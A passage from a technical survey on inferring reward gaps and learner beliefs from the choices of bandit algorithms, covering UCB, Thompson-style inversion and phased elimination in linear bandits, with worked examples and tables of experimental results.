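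In one experiment, the learner chose among 20 protocols at high temperature. Averaged over 250 runs, the estimates for three randomly chosen protocols became more accurate with more rounds. In another, the learner chose among four protocols, and the observer estimated the lifetime of one that performed similarly at low and high temperatures. The error was smaller at low temperature, where the expected lifetimes range from 901 to 962, compared with 573 to 1,208 at high temperature. At low temperature, no protocol is much worse than the best, so the learner tries each of them often.

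A further test used α = 0.001, which makes the learner explore almost as little as at α = 0. The error fell in every protocol tested as the games grew from 25,000 to 45,000 and then 70,000 rounds. An observer can therefore learn from an efficient search, although these games were far longer than any series of battery tests a laboratory is likely to run.

The gene-expression experiments have many more arms. They use data from a study of influenza in fruit flies, in which researchers suppressed one gene at a time and measured how well the virus multiplied. Guo and colleagues treated the 12,979 genes as arms and drew subsets of 100, 200 and 400, all containing one particular gene. The estimation error for that gene hardly depended on the size of the subset. In Theorem 2, the number of arms, K, appears only as √K inside a logarithm, so going from 100 arms to 400 with the same pull count adds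 0.69 to that logarithm.

In all of these experiments, the learner was a program that used exactly the confidence width the observer assumed. The experiments therefore test whether the estimators work when that assumption holds, but not how well they would work on the record of a person, or of a laboratory that changed its search partway through.

### If the observer does not know the confidence width

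Petriconi and colleagues call this a white-box setting because the observer knows exactly how the learner makes decisions. Guo and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the observer knows the learner uses elimination or UCB but doesn't know the constants in its confidence width. The observer can then estimate the gaps only up to a scaling factor shared by all arms.

This limit is unavoidable if the unit of reward is also unknown. Suppose one learner receives twice the rewards of another and uses confidence widths twice as large. Every score doubles, so their order stays the same and the two learners make identical choices. The gaps differ by a factor of two, but this difference cannot be detected from the choices alone.

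Ratios of gaps survive. Write the confidence width as B/√n, with B unknown. Procedure 2 then gives

Δ̂_3 / Δ̂_2 = (1/√n_3 − 1/√n_1) / (1/√n_2 − 1/√n_1),

and B has cancelled. Take three arms with means of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and a UCB learner that pulls arm 2 about 656 times and arm 3 about 168 times in a million rounds. The ratio is 2.0, so the observer can tell that arm 3 is twice as far below the best arm as arm 2 is. Guo and colleagues note that such comparisons are often all that an application needs. With only two arms there is just one gap and nothing to compare it with, so the observer learns only which arm is better.

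Assuming the wrong constants can cause large errors. If the observer assumed α = 0.25 when this learner used α = 0, every estimated gap would be about three times too large, so gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 would appear as 0.60 and 1.19. The estimate of 1.19 would reveal the mistake, because rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, but 0.60 would look plausible. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. If the assumed width is 10 per cent too large, a gap of 0.2 appears as 0.22. That error is as large as the random error after 656 pulls, and a longer record does not reduce it.

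A laboratory could fix the scale if it already knew the difference between two charging protocols from a separate test. It would find the value of B that reproduces this difference and apply it to all the others. The timing of the pulls may also help with some learners. Chen and Lu study a version of UCB whose confidence width grows with the current round t, as √(2 log t/n) does. The pull count of a worse arm then follows the width's growth, so an observer could tell logarithmic growth from growth like a power of t, but could not determine the constant multiplier. Guo and colleagues' learners set the width from the total number of rounds at the start, so their pull counts do not provide this information.

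## Randomised learners and the recovery of their beliefs

The switching-round method works for elimination and UCB because these learners follow fixed rules, so the timing of their pulls closely limits the belief gap. A Thompson learner may pull arm 2 either because its estimate for that arm is high or because the random draw was high, so its choices do not closely limit the gap.

Suppose a learner would pull arm 2 with probability 0.30 if its belief gap were 0.157, and with probability 0.09 if the gap were 0.4. A pull of arm 2 favours the smaller gap by about three to one, but does not rule out the larger one. The last pull of arm 2 is equally weak evidence, because it is only the last round in which the draws favoured that arm. Guo and colleagues left randomised learners as an open problem and noted that the problem matters for studying people, who often randomise their choices.

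Petriconi and colleagues instead estimate the probability of each choice and work back from these probabilities to the learner's beliefs.

### Beliefs instead of true rewards

Petriconi and colleagues aim to estimate the learner's belief gap in each round. They measure it from the arm that the learner pulled most over the whole game, because the observer cannot see which arm is best. Rewards affect the choices only through the learner's beliefs, so they argue that, without further information, these beliefs are all that an observer can learn about the rewards. The beliefs may be wrong, and they change as rewards come in.

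Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, had already argued for recovering beliefs. They distinguish what a decision-maker ought to be optimising from what the decision-maker appears to be optimising at a given time. Their main example is liver transplant allocation, where medical knowledge has changed over the decades. To find out whether a new guideline changed practice, a health authority needs to know what doctors believed before and after it, even if those beliefs were mistaken.

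Petriconi and colleagues suggest that a second learner facing the same choices could start from the recovered beliefs and do better than the first. They also mention a privacy risk, since the recovered gaps may expose a user's sensitive preferences.

### From choice probabilities to belief gaps

Suppose the learner's belief about arm a is a bell curve with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. (In this section μ_a is the learner's current estimate, not the true mean.) With two arms and independent beliefs, the probability that a Thompson learner pulls arm 1 is

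Φ( (μ_1 − μ_2) / √(σ_1² + σ_2²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* derives this formula with an extra factor that scales the uncertainty. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* uses the same ratio of estimated difference to total uncertainty to model people's choices.

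With more than two arms there is no such simple formula, because each draw has to beat the highest of several others. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, approximate the probabilities by replacing that random maximum with a fixed threshold κ. The probability of pulling arm a is then

q_a = Φ((μ_a − κ)/σ_a),

with κ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. The sum falls steadily as κ rises, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.

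Petriconi and colleagues turn this approximation into a learning rule. Their reference learner calculates q_a for every arm, picks an arm at random with those probabilities, and updates its beliefs after seeing the reward. They also allow other increasing functions v in place of Φ, so that q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a). The main alternative is

Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)²/8).

With Ψ, regret provably grows no faster than √(TK), up to logarithmic factors. No such guarantee is known for Φ, although its probabilities are closer to those of Thompson sampling.

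The observer can now reverse the formula. Applying the inverse of v to q_a gives

z_a = v⁻¹(q_a) = (μ_a − κ)/σ_a,

and therefore μ_a = κ + σ_a·z_a. The observer does not know κ, but it is the same for every arm, so it cancels when one mean is subtracted from another:

belief gap of arm a = σ_best·z_best − σ_a·z_a,

where "best" stands for the most-pulled arm.

The standard deviations come from the choices. For a Gaussian learner with independent prior beliefs,

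σ_a² = 1 / (1/σ_0² + n_a/s²),

where σ_0² is the prior variance, s² is the variance of the rewards around their mean, and n_a is the pull count so far. The size of the rewards does not appear in this formula. An observer who knows σ_0 and s can therefore calculate how uncertain the learner is about each arm, even without seeing a single payout.

For example, let both variances be 1, and suppose that the learner has pulled arm 1 on 99 occasions and arm 2 on 24. Then σ_1 = 1/√100 = 0.1 and σ_2 = 1/√25 = 0.2. If the learner now pulls the arms with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and v is Φ, then z_1 = 0.524 and z_2 = −0.524, so the belief gap is

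0.1 × 0.524 + 0.2 × 0.524 = 0.157.

If the learner's estimate for arm 1 is 0.6, its estimate for arm 2 is about 0.443 and κ is about 0.548. In this ideal case the observer recovers the belief gap exactly, however few rounds the learner has played.

### Why inversion fails once the learner settles

In practice the observer has only estimates of the probabilities, and the inverse function can magnify the errors in those estimates. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 2.9 at a probability of 0.3 but about 300 at 0.001. In the example above, estimates of 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 would change the gap from 0.157 to 0.149. But an arm with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. If it never appears, the observer would estimate its probability as zero, and the inverse function would give an infinite gap.

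The standard deviations offset some of this magnification, because they multiply the z values and shrink as the learner gains experience. Petriconi and colleagues prove that if the estimated probabilities are within η of the true ones, the error in the gap is at most

(σ_best + σ_a) · c · η,

where c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range in which the probabilities can lie.

The table shows how the two effects combine for a learner with a fixed belief gap of 0.2, a reward variance of 1 and a negligible prior. The arms have equal pull counts for simplicity, though a real learner would increasingly favour arm 1.

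| Pulls of each arm | Probability of arm 2 | Slope of Φ⁻¹ | Approximate gap error when the probability is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 4.1 | 0.0008 |
| 400 | 0.023 | 19 | 0.0019 |
| 900 | 0.0013 | 226 | 0.015 |

At first the falling uncertainty outweighs the steeper slope, so inversion becomes slightly more accurate. Once the learner rarely pulls arm 2, the slope dominates and the error grows quickly.

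### Relevant rounds and coverage

Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only rounds they call relevant. For a threshold γ between 0 and 1/2, a round is relevant if the learner pulls an arm other than the most-pulled one, and both arms had a probability of at least γ of being pulled in that round. The coverage C is the share of all T rounds that are relevant.

A higher threshold γ keeps the probabilities further from 0 and 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steep, but excludes more rounds. In the setting of the table, the probability of choosing arm 2 stays above 0.3 for about the first 27 pulls of each arm, and above 0.1 for about the first 164. Lowering γ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the steepest slope of Φ⁻¹ from 2.9 to 5.7.

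To measure the observer's success over a whole game, Petriconi and colleagues add up the errors in the relevant rounds and divide by T:

coverage-weighted error = C × (average error in the relevant rounds).

The coverage-weighted error can fall even when the observer learns nothing more. If 200 of the first 2,000 rounds are relevant and their average error is 0.05, the coverage-weighted error is 0.005. If the learner then pulls its favourite arm for another 18,000 rounds, coverage drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and the coverage-weighted error drops to 0.0005. The average error in the relevant rounds stays at 0.05.

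Petriconi and colleagues justify dividing by T because the gap is zero by definition whenever the learner pulls the most-pulled arm. They also state that the observer cannot influence coverage, which depends on the learner. But the resulting coverage-weighted error is a poor test of whether inversion works in long games. A no-regret learner with a single best arm eventually pulls that arm in almost every round, so coverage tends to zero. Belief gaps in relevant rounds are bounded, because a large enough gap would push one of the probabilities below γ. The coverage-weighted error would therefore tend to zero even for an observer who answered "zero" in every round. The average error in the relevant rounds is more informative.

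Their main theorem bounds the coverage-weighted error. If every estimated probability is within η of the true one and 2η is less than γ, then, leaving out a term of order 1/T,

coverage-weighted error ≤ c · η · (A/√T + t*/T).

Here t* is the number of rounds in which the learner pulls an arm other than the one it pulls most, and A grows only like √log T for a fixed number of independent arms. For a no-regret learner with a single best arm, the bracket tends to zero on average as the number of rounds grows. This happens because the learner becomes more certain and concentrates on one arm. The estimates of the probabilities do not improve, since η stays the same.

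### Estimating the probabilities from choices

The observer sees one choice per round, and a single choice gives little information about the probability behind it. The problem becomes much easier if the learner updates its beliefs only between batches of m rounds. Large website tests often work this way, because feedback arrives late or frequent updates take too many resources. Within a batch the probabilities stay fixed, so the m choices are independent draws from one distribution, and the share of them that goes to each arm estimates that arm's probability. *IBCB* (2024) earlier studied an inverse problem in which an expert also updates its policy only between batches.

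With K arms and B batches, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the error that holds for every arm and every batch at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

η = √( log(2KB/δ) / (2m) ).

The next table applies this formula to four arms, 20,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. The last column is 2η, which γ must exceed for the theorem to apply.

| Batch size | Number of batches | Limit on the probability error | Threshold must exceed |
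|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.09 |

Larger batches make the frequencies more accurate but slow the learner, which acts on old beliefs until the batch ends. In the bound for batched learners, the main term inside the bracket grows like √m while η shrinks like 1/√m, so the two effects nearly cancel. Larger batches still help only because a smaller η keeps the estimated probabilities out of the steep parts of the inverse function. They also increase a further term, which is proportional to m/T.

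Petriconi and colleagues tested these three batch sizes in 100 simulated games of 20,000 rounds. The four arms had means of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, rewards had a variance of 1, and the learner used Ψ. Raising γ made inversion more stable but reduced coverage, as expected. Larger batches gave more accurate frequencies and brought the observer's set of relevant rounds closer to the true set.

These simulations are a weaker test of gap recovery than they may seem, which Petriconi and colleagues do not discuss. The learner starts with the same prior for every arm, so during the first batch it pulls each arm with probability 1/4 and every belief gap is zero. After a first batch of 500, it has pulled each arm about 125 times. If it then believes that the second-best arm is worse than the best by 1/3, the true difference, it pulls that arm with a probability of only about 0.08. With batches of 2,000,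 this falls to about 0.02. For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25, most relevant rounds should therefore come from the first batch, when every belief gap is zero.

Larger batches also extend this uninformed phase. The learner pulls an arm other than its eventual favourite in about three quarters of the first batch, which is roughly 375 rounds with the smallest batches (500 rounds) and 1,500 with the largest (2,000 rounds). Inversion is noisy even in this phase, as the estimated gap between two equally likely arms has a standard error of about 0.10 with the smallest batches and about 0.05 with the largest.

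Two further experiments dropped the batches. In one, the observer received up to 500 extra draws from the learner's choice distribution in every round, without affecting the learner. An observer could get these draws from software that can be queried repeatedly, but not from a friend gambling at a casino. Accuracy improved with more draws, and estimating every probability well was harder with more arms.

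In the other experiment, the observer used only the ordinary record and estimated the current probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The standard error is up to 0.11 for a window of 20 choices and up to 0.05 for a window of 100. Longer windows are more precise but mix choices made under different beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues give no guarantee for this method. The errors generally shrank as the learner settled, but fewer rounds are relevant at that stage. Hüyük and colleagues share information between rounds in a more structured way, by assuming either that the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or that the beliefs change smoothly over time.

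### Learners that only approximate the model

A Thompson learner's choice probabilities do not exactly match the reference learner's. In the two-armed example, the same choice probabilities imply different belief gaps depending on how the learner chooses.

| Rule that produced the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | Belief gap |
|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 0.117 |
| Reference learner with Φ | 0.157 |
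| Reference learner with Ψ | 0.215 |

The first two rows differ because, with two arms, the Φ rule divides the gap by σ_1 + σ_2, while Thompson sampling divides it by √(σ_1² + σ_2²). An observer who applies the Φ inverse to a Thompson learner therefore overestimates the belief gap by up to 41 per cent, and the overestimate is greatest when the learner is equally uncertain about both arms. More accurate choice frequencies do not remove this error. If the observer knows that a two-armed learner uses Thompson sampling, inverting the exact formula is better.

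Petriconi and colleagues allow for such differences with two tolerances. The policy mismatch ε is the largest difference between the learner's choice probabilities and those of the reference learner with the same history. The gap mismatch is the largest difference, again with the same history, between their belief gaps for the arm pulled. If 2ε is less than γ, the theorem holds with ε in place of η and the gap mismatch added as a separate term.

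A Thompson learner that uses the same Gaussian prior and update rule as the reference has no gap mismatch. With two arms and the Φ rule, its policy mismatch is at most about 0.083, so the theorem applies for thresholds above about 0.17. With Ψ and equal uncertainty about both arms, the mismatch reaches about 0.13. Menet and colleagues compared both rules with the true probabilities in problems with many options. For randomly generated independent beliefs, the average total variation distance was 4.7 per cent for Φ and 9.9 per cent for Ψ. For beliefs from a one-dimensional Gaussian process, in which the values of neighbouring options are correlated, it was 13.7 per cent for Φ and 37.0 per cent for Ψ.

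Petriconi and colleagues applied the Ψ inverse to three other kinds of learner in games of 2,000 rounds with the same four arms and γ = 0.4. The first was Thompson sampling. The second was Maillard sampling, in which the probability of choosing an arm falls exponentially with its pull count times the square of its estimated gap. The third was Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which adds random noise to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. They gave the observer the exact choice probabilities, so the experiment tested only the effect of using the wrong model.

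Of these three, Thompson sampling had the smallest error in the relevant rounds and Maillard sampling the largest. The average error levelled off once few new relevant rounds appeared, while the coverage-weighted error kept falling. Using the Φ inverse instead reduced the errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. Petriconi and colleagues also applied the Ψ inverse to a learner that used Φ. The error stayed bounded, though it was not zero, which they take as evidence that the method tolerates a moderately wrong choice of v.

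The results include only games in which 2ε was less than γ, a restriction that favours learners that behave like the reference. With eight arms and the Φ inverse, only three of the Maillard games met this condition. A threshold of 0.4 also requires two arms to share at least 80 per cent of the probability, which rarely happens with eight arms. The coverage-weighted error was very small in those games, but Petriconi and colleagues warn that this mainly reflects the lack of relevant rounds.

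Inversion also depends on knowing the learner's prior and the variance of the rewards. In another test, the observer assumed a prior variance for one arm that was between a quarter and four times the correct value. The errors were largest early and usually faded. For example, an observer who assumes a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 calculates a σ of 0.89 instead of 0.71 after one pull, but both assumptions give 0.10 after 99 pulls.

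Petriconi and colleagues did not test the effect of assuming a wrong reward variance, which would do more lasting harm. After many pulls σ_a is close to s/√n_a, so an observer who assumes twice the correct s infers roughly twice the correct belief gap in every later round. As with an unknown confidence width in UCB, the observer can recover the ratios between gaps but not their scale.

### From the learner's beliefs to the true rewards

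A perfectly recovered belief still contains the learner's sampling error. In the example with a belief gap of 0.157, the learner has pulled the arms 99 and 24 times, and its belief about the difference between their means has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. An observer who recovers the belief gap exactly and shares the learner's prior can conclude only that the true gap probably lies between −0.28 and 0.60, so arm 2 might be the better arm. The lower bound on the error in estimating the true rewards still holds under exact inversion, because it applies even to an observer who sees every payout.

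The restriction to relevant rounds makes it harder to infer the true gap, because inversion is most stable in the rounds where the learner is least sure which arm is better. Under the Φ rule, an arm can have a probability of at least γ only if its belief gap is no more than |Φ⁻¹(γ)|·(σ_best + σ_a). At γ = 0.4, the belief gap is at most 0.36 times its own standard deviation, so the learner cannot distinguish it from zero on its evidence. For the belief gap to reach two standard deviations in a relevant round, the threshold γ must be below about 0.08.

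With UCB, by contrast, the observer uses the learner's beliefs late in the game. After 656 pulls of arm 2 in the million-round example, the belief gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.019. A Thompson learner's later choices also contain evidence about the true gap, but it lies in how often the learner pulls the worse arm over many rounds rather than in its probabilities in any one round. With two arms and Gaussian rewards of variance 1, an observer can estimate the true gap with the same pull-count formula as for UCB, √(2 log T/n_2). This formula needs no choice probabilities, but it gives a single number for the whole game and does not show how the learner's beliefs changed.

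## Linear rewards over many actions

A film service with 4,000 titles cannot show each one to a user often enough to estimate every reward separately. It can instead describe each film by a few numbers, such as how funny or how violent it is, and assume that these numbers affect the user's enjoyment in the same way for every film. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its mean reward is the inner product

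⟨x, θ⟩ = x_1θ_1 + … + x_dθ_d,

where θ is an unknown vector of weights. The observer now tries to estimate θ, which determines the mean reward of every action.

Suppose the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. Then (0.5, 0.5) must have a mean reward of 0.4, even if the learner has never pulled it. An action's pull count therefore no longer limits how accurately anyone can estimate its reward. What matters is how much the learner has explored each direction of θ. For a vector u of length 1, this amount is

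G(u) = E[ Σ_t ⟨x_t, u⟩² ],

where x_t is the action in round t. Take two instances whose parameters differ by ε in direction u, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each pull of x adds ε²⟨x, u⟩²/2 to the KL divergence, so the full record has a divergence of ε²G(u)/2. The two-instance argument then gives

larger expected error ≥ 1/(4√G(u)).

This is the bound for unrelated arms with G(u) in place of the expected pull count.

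### Phased elimination

Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study a learner that uses phased elimination, the linear counterpart of successive elimination. They take the algorithm from Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Finitely Many Arms*. It runs in phases ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …, each with a tolerance ε_ℓ = 2^(−ℓ). In each phase, the learner does the following:

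1. It chooses the share π(x) of pulls for each surviving action that maximises the determinant of Σ π(x)xxᵀ. This choice, a G-optimal design, makes the least certain of the estimated rewards as accurate as possible.
2. It pulls each action x about 2dπ(x)/(ιε_ℓ)² · log(Kℓ(ℓ+1)/δ) times. Here K is the number of actions, δ controls the probability of failure, and ι is an accuracy setting between 0 and 1.
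3. It fits θ by least squares to the rewards from this phase alone. With high probability, the estimated reward of every surviving action is then within ιε_ℓ of its true mean.
4. It discards every action whose estimated reward is more than 2ε_ℓ below the highest estimate.
5. It halves the tolerance and starts the next phase, which is about four times as long.

Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than √(dT log K).

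### Four actions in two dimensions

Let θ = (1, 0.05), ι = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The table shows what happens to four actions if all the estimates are as accurate as guaranteed in step 3.

| Action | Mean reward | Gap | Phase in which the learner discards it | Pulls in phases 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | never | 23,800 |
| B = (0.8, 0.4) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4 | 465,600 |
| C = (0.8, −0.4) | 0.78 | 0.22 | 4 | 465,600 |
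| D = (0.2, 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 23,800 |

In phases 1 and 2, the optimal design splits the pulls equally between A and D, so the learner estimates the rewards of B and C without pulling them. After the learner discards D, the design splits the pulls between B and C. The learner does not return to A, the best action, until it has discarded B and C. After 979,000 rounds, an observer who ranked the actions by pull count would rank the best action equal to the worst.

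The pulls alone do not show which actions survive. In phases 3 and 4 the learner does not pull A, and it would not pull A if it had discarded it either. Guha and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the observer the list of surviving actions in every phase. They also provide μ*, the best action and the learner's settings, so the observer has considerably more than a record of choices. They note that the observer could use the most-pulled action in place of the best one, but in this example that would work only after the learner had played A for long enough in later phases.

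### What the phase of elimination reveals

The procedure resembles the switching-round method for unrelated arms. If the learner discards an action in phase ℓ, the action's estimated reward is more than 2ε_ℓ below the highest estimate. The learner kept it one phase earlier, when the threshold was 2ε_(ℓ−1) = 4ε_ℓ. Allowing for errors in the estimates, the action's true gap satisfies

2(1 − ι)ε_ℓ < Δ ≤ 4(1 + ι)ε_ℓ.

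(Some of the signs before ι differ in Guha and colleagues' lemma, but these are the limits that the elimination rule implies.)

With ι = 0.1, the upper limit is about 2.4 times the lower one. The threshold here halves between phases, so the observer learns each gap only to within a factor of about two. In ordinary elimination, the threshold drops only slightly from one epoch to the next, so the observer can infer the belief gap almost exactly from an arm's last pull.

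Guha and colleagues' estimator uses d actions that the learner discarded in the last phase, L. It assigns the same reward to each of them,

μ* − 2(1 + ι)ε_L,

and fits θ̂ by least squares. If the d actions are linearly independent, θ̂ reproduces these rewards exactly. In two dimensions, θ̂ is therefore perpendicular to the line through the two chosen actions.

In the example, the observer uses B and C and assigns each a reward of 1 − 2.2 × 0.0625 = 0.8625. Solving the two equations gives θ̂ = (1.078, 0). The true θ is (1, 0.05), so the relative error, ‖θ̂ − θ‖/‖θ‖, is about 9 per cent.

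Since A has a reward of 1, θ_1 must be 1. The record's limits on the gaps of B and C then put θ_2 between −0.19 and 0.19, whereas knowing only that A is the best action would put it between −0.5 and 0.5. Waiting longer would not narrow the range, because the learner pulls only A from phase 5 onwards. With a fixed, finite set of actions, the observer's error therefore does not tend to zero. A consistent estimate requires a denser set of actions as the game gets longer, so that the learner still has close competitors to discard in later phases.

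### How the shape of the action set determines the rate

The observer needs actions that are close to the best one in reward but point in clearly different directions. The reward estimate for each chosen action is off by at most 2(1 + ι)ε_L, so actions eliminated later have more accurate estimates. But if the chosen actions are nearly parallel, solving for θ magnifies the errors. The condition number of the matrix whose rows are the chosen actions measures this magnification.

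Guha and colleagues handle this by taking d evenly spaced planes that all contain the best action. Near each plane, the observer looks for an action that the learner discarded in phase L and whose angle from the best action, measured within the plane, is at least

β = (3(1 − ι)ε_L)^(1/ω).

The constant ω > 1 describes the shape of the action set around the best action. Roughly, near each plane there must be an action that is worse than the best action by Δ and at least Δ^(1/ω) radians away from it. For Δ = 0.01, this minimum angle is 0.1 radians (6 degrees) if ω = 2 and 0.32 radians (18 degrees) if ω = 4.

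On a circle or sphere, an action at angle τ from the best is worse by about τ²/2 when θ has length 1, so ω = 2. At a sharp corner of a polygon, the gap grows in proportion to τ, so ω = 1 and the theorem does not guarantee convergence. A flatter boundary gives a larger ω. The constant also depends on the direction of θ. For example, the curve |x_1|⁵ + |x_2|⁵ = 1 looks like a square with rounded corners. If θ points along an axis, the best action is in the middle of a flat side and ω is 5, but for most other directions ω is 2. Guha and colleagues also construct a two-dimensional example for every ω, with one action on either side of the best at angle β.

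The rate follows from three quantities:

- The error in the assigned rewards is of order ε_L.
- The condition number is of order 1/β, or ε_L^(−1/ω), so the error in θ̂ is of order ε_L^(1−1/ω).
- The last phase takes up most of the game and its length is proportional to 1/ε_L², so ε_L is of order 1/√T.

Combining them gives

‖θ̂ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖ = O( T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)) ),

apart from logarithmic factors and for a fixed dimension. At ω = 2 the error falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. At ω = 4 it falls like T^(−3/8), and halving it takes about 6.3 times as many. As ω grows, the rate approaches T^(−1/2). The bound also grows with the dimension, like d^(3/4) at ω = 2 and almost linearly for very large ω.

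Guha and colleagues do not discuss how much of this accuracy comes from telling the observer which action is best. Knowing the best action already restricts θ, because no other action can have a higher reward. If the best action is surrounded on every side by actions that are worse by Δ and lie Δ^(1/ω) radians away, this restriction alone determines the direction of θ to within an angle of order Δ^(1−1/ω). When Δ is of order ε_L, this matches the theorem's rate. On a complete sphere, the best action points exactly along θ, so an observer who knows that action and μ* needs no record. In the four-action example, the phases narrowed the range for θ_2 by a factor of 2.7. The record matters more to an observer who has to identify the best action from the learner's choices.

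### Directions that the learner stops exploring

Guha and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every instance with parameter θ_1 there is a second instance, with the same actions and a parameter θ_2, such that any estimator satisfies

max( E‖θ̂ − θ_1‖, E‖θ̂ − θ_2‖ ) = Ω̃( √(d/T) ).

The symbol Ω̃ means "at least of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors". The proof moves θ a short distance in a random direction and, as in the proof for unrelated arms, lets the observer see the rewards.

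The proof mistakenly omits the square root in Pinsker's inequality. It also relies on an upper limit on exploration that it attributes to *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), which proves a lower limit instead. The result still holds. If no action is longer than 1, the values of G(u) in d perpendicular directions add up to at most T, so at least one of them is at most T/d. The formula at the start of this section then gives a lower bound of ¼√(d/T) for Gaussian noise of variance 1. However, this argument does not cover an observer who knows μ* and the best action, because moving θ may change both.

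The lower bound matches the upper bound's dependence on T only in the limit of large ω. Even there, the upper bound grows like d and the lower bound like √d. At ω = 2, the upper bound scales as T^(−1/4) and the lower bound as T^(−1/2), which leaves open whether a much more accurate estimator exists.

A learner with low regret soon concentrates on actions close to the best one, so it explores the other directions far less than T/d. On the unit sphere, an action with a component s perpendicular to θ adds at least ‖θ‖s²/2 to regret, so the values of G(u) in the d − 1 perpendicular directions add up to at most 2R/‖θ‖, where R is the expected regret. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, prove that the best achievable regret on the sphere is of order d√T. At that level of regret, G(u) is at most of order √T in the least explored direction, so the error of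 an observer who is not told the best action cannot fall faster than T^(−1/4). This is the rate of Guha and colleagues' estimator at ω = 2.

The same reasoning covers other shapes where the gap grows like τ^ω in every direction. In the last phase, the surviving actions are within an angle of order ε_L^(1/ω) of the best action. After about 1/ε_L² pulls, G(u) is of order ε_L^(2/ω−2), which gives a lower bound of order ε_L^(1−1/ω). The estimator's rate is therefore close to the best possible for this learner, although Guha and colleagues' own lower bound does not establish this.

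Banerjee and colleagues give a limit in the other direction. If the action set curves suitably around the best action, as a sphere or an ellipsoid does, then for any learner with regret of order √T, G(u) is at least of order √T in every direction. Nearby actions have almost the same reward, so even a learner that seeks only reward keeps trying them. They conclude that someone who sees the rewards can estimate θ to within order T^(−1/4), again the rate at ω = 2. In their simulations of Thompson sampling on spheres, averaged over 20 runs, exploration of the least explored direction grew somewhat faster than √T.

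A finite set of actions with fixed reward gaps requires much less exploration. *The End of Optimism* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows that a low-regret learner must still explore every direction, but the guaranteed amount of exploration grows only like log T. If a learner explores a direction no more than this, the lower bound on the observer's error shrinks only like 1/√log T, as it does for unrelated arms. The paper also shows that UCB-style learners and Thompson sampling can have far higher regret than the best possible in linear bandits. These learners may stop pulling a clearly bad action even when its reward would show which of the better actions is best, and the observer then loses that evidence too.

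### Simulated actions, films and music

Guha and colleagues tested the estimator on 4,000 random actions from the surfaces of three shapes, in three to eight dimensions. The shapes were the ℓ1 ball (a diamond in two dimensions), the ordinary ball and the ℓ5 ball (the rounded square described above). Rewards had a noise variance of 0.02, the learner ran for three to six phases, and each setting had 100 trials.

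They also used 25 million film ratings from MovieLens and 130,000 ratings of digital music from Amazon. From each dataset they sampled 6,000 users and 4,000 items and factorised the ratings into a vector for each user and each item. They picked ten users at random, took each user's vector as θ, and ran the learner for six phases with the items as actions, so the algorithm made the choices, not the users.

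The table compares the observer's relative error with that of the learner's own final estimate. An observer who always answered θ̂ = 0 would have a relative error of 1.

| Actions | Dimension | Observer's error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 3 | 0.247 | 0.053 |
| ℓ1 ball | 8 | 0.587 | 1.392 |
| Ordinary ball | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary ball | 8 | 0.281 | 1.136 |
| ℓ5 ball | 3 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
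| ℓ5 ball | 8 | 0.379 | 0.722 |
| MovieLens films | 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens films | 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 |
| Amazon music | 2 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Amazon music | 8 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

In eight dimensions, the observer is sometimes more accurate than the learner, probably because the observer knows μ* and the best action. The learner must rely on rewards from the last phase, when the surviving actions point in similar directions. On the ordinary ball, multiplying the best action by μ* gives an estimate of θ without any record. With 4,000 random actions, its typical error would be about 0.03 in three dimensions and 0.37 in eight, so the record does improve the observer's estimate.

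With two-dimensional film vectors, the observer's error is about 77 times the learner's. The vectors are scattered, and the best film may well be an isolated point at their edge, much like the sharp corner for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

In six to eight dimensions, the error on the three balls fell roughly like T^(−0.41) to T^(−0.49). This is faster than the theorem's T^(−0.25) for a sphere, but these simulations do not meet its conditions. In eight dimensions, with θ of length 1, the theorem requires an action within 1/64 of each chosen plane even if the learner stops after three phases. Among 4,000 random points on the sphere, the nearest to a given plane is typically about 0.25 away. Because the actions are so sparse, the angles between the chosen ones probably do not shrink, so the error falls almost in proportion to ε_L. In longer games, the learner would run out of close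 competitors to discard.

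## Observers who do not know the learning algorithm

Every estimator so far requires the observer to know how the learner turns rewards into choices. For a UCB learner, the observer needs the confidence width, and for a randomised learner, a formula for the choice probabilities. Someone watching a person or a competitor's software rarely has either. The weaker assumption that the learner is competent, and therefore has low regret, is easier to defend.

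### What a regret bound implies about the gaps

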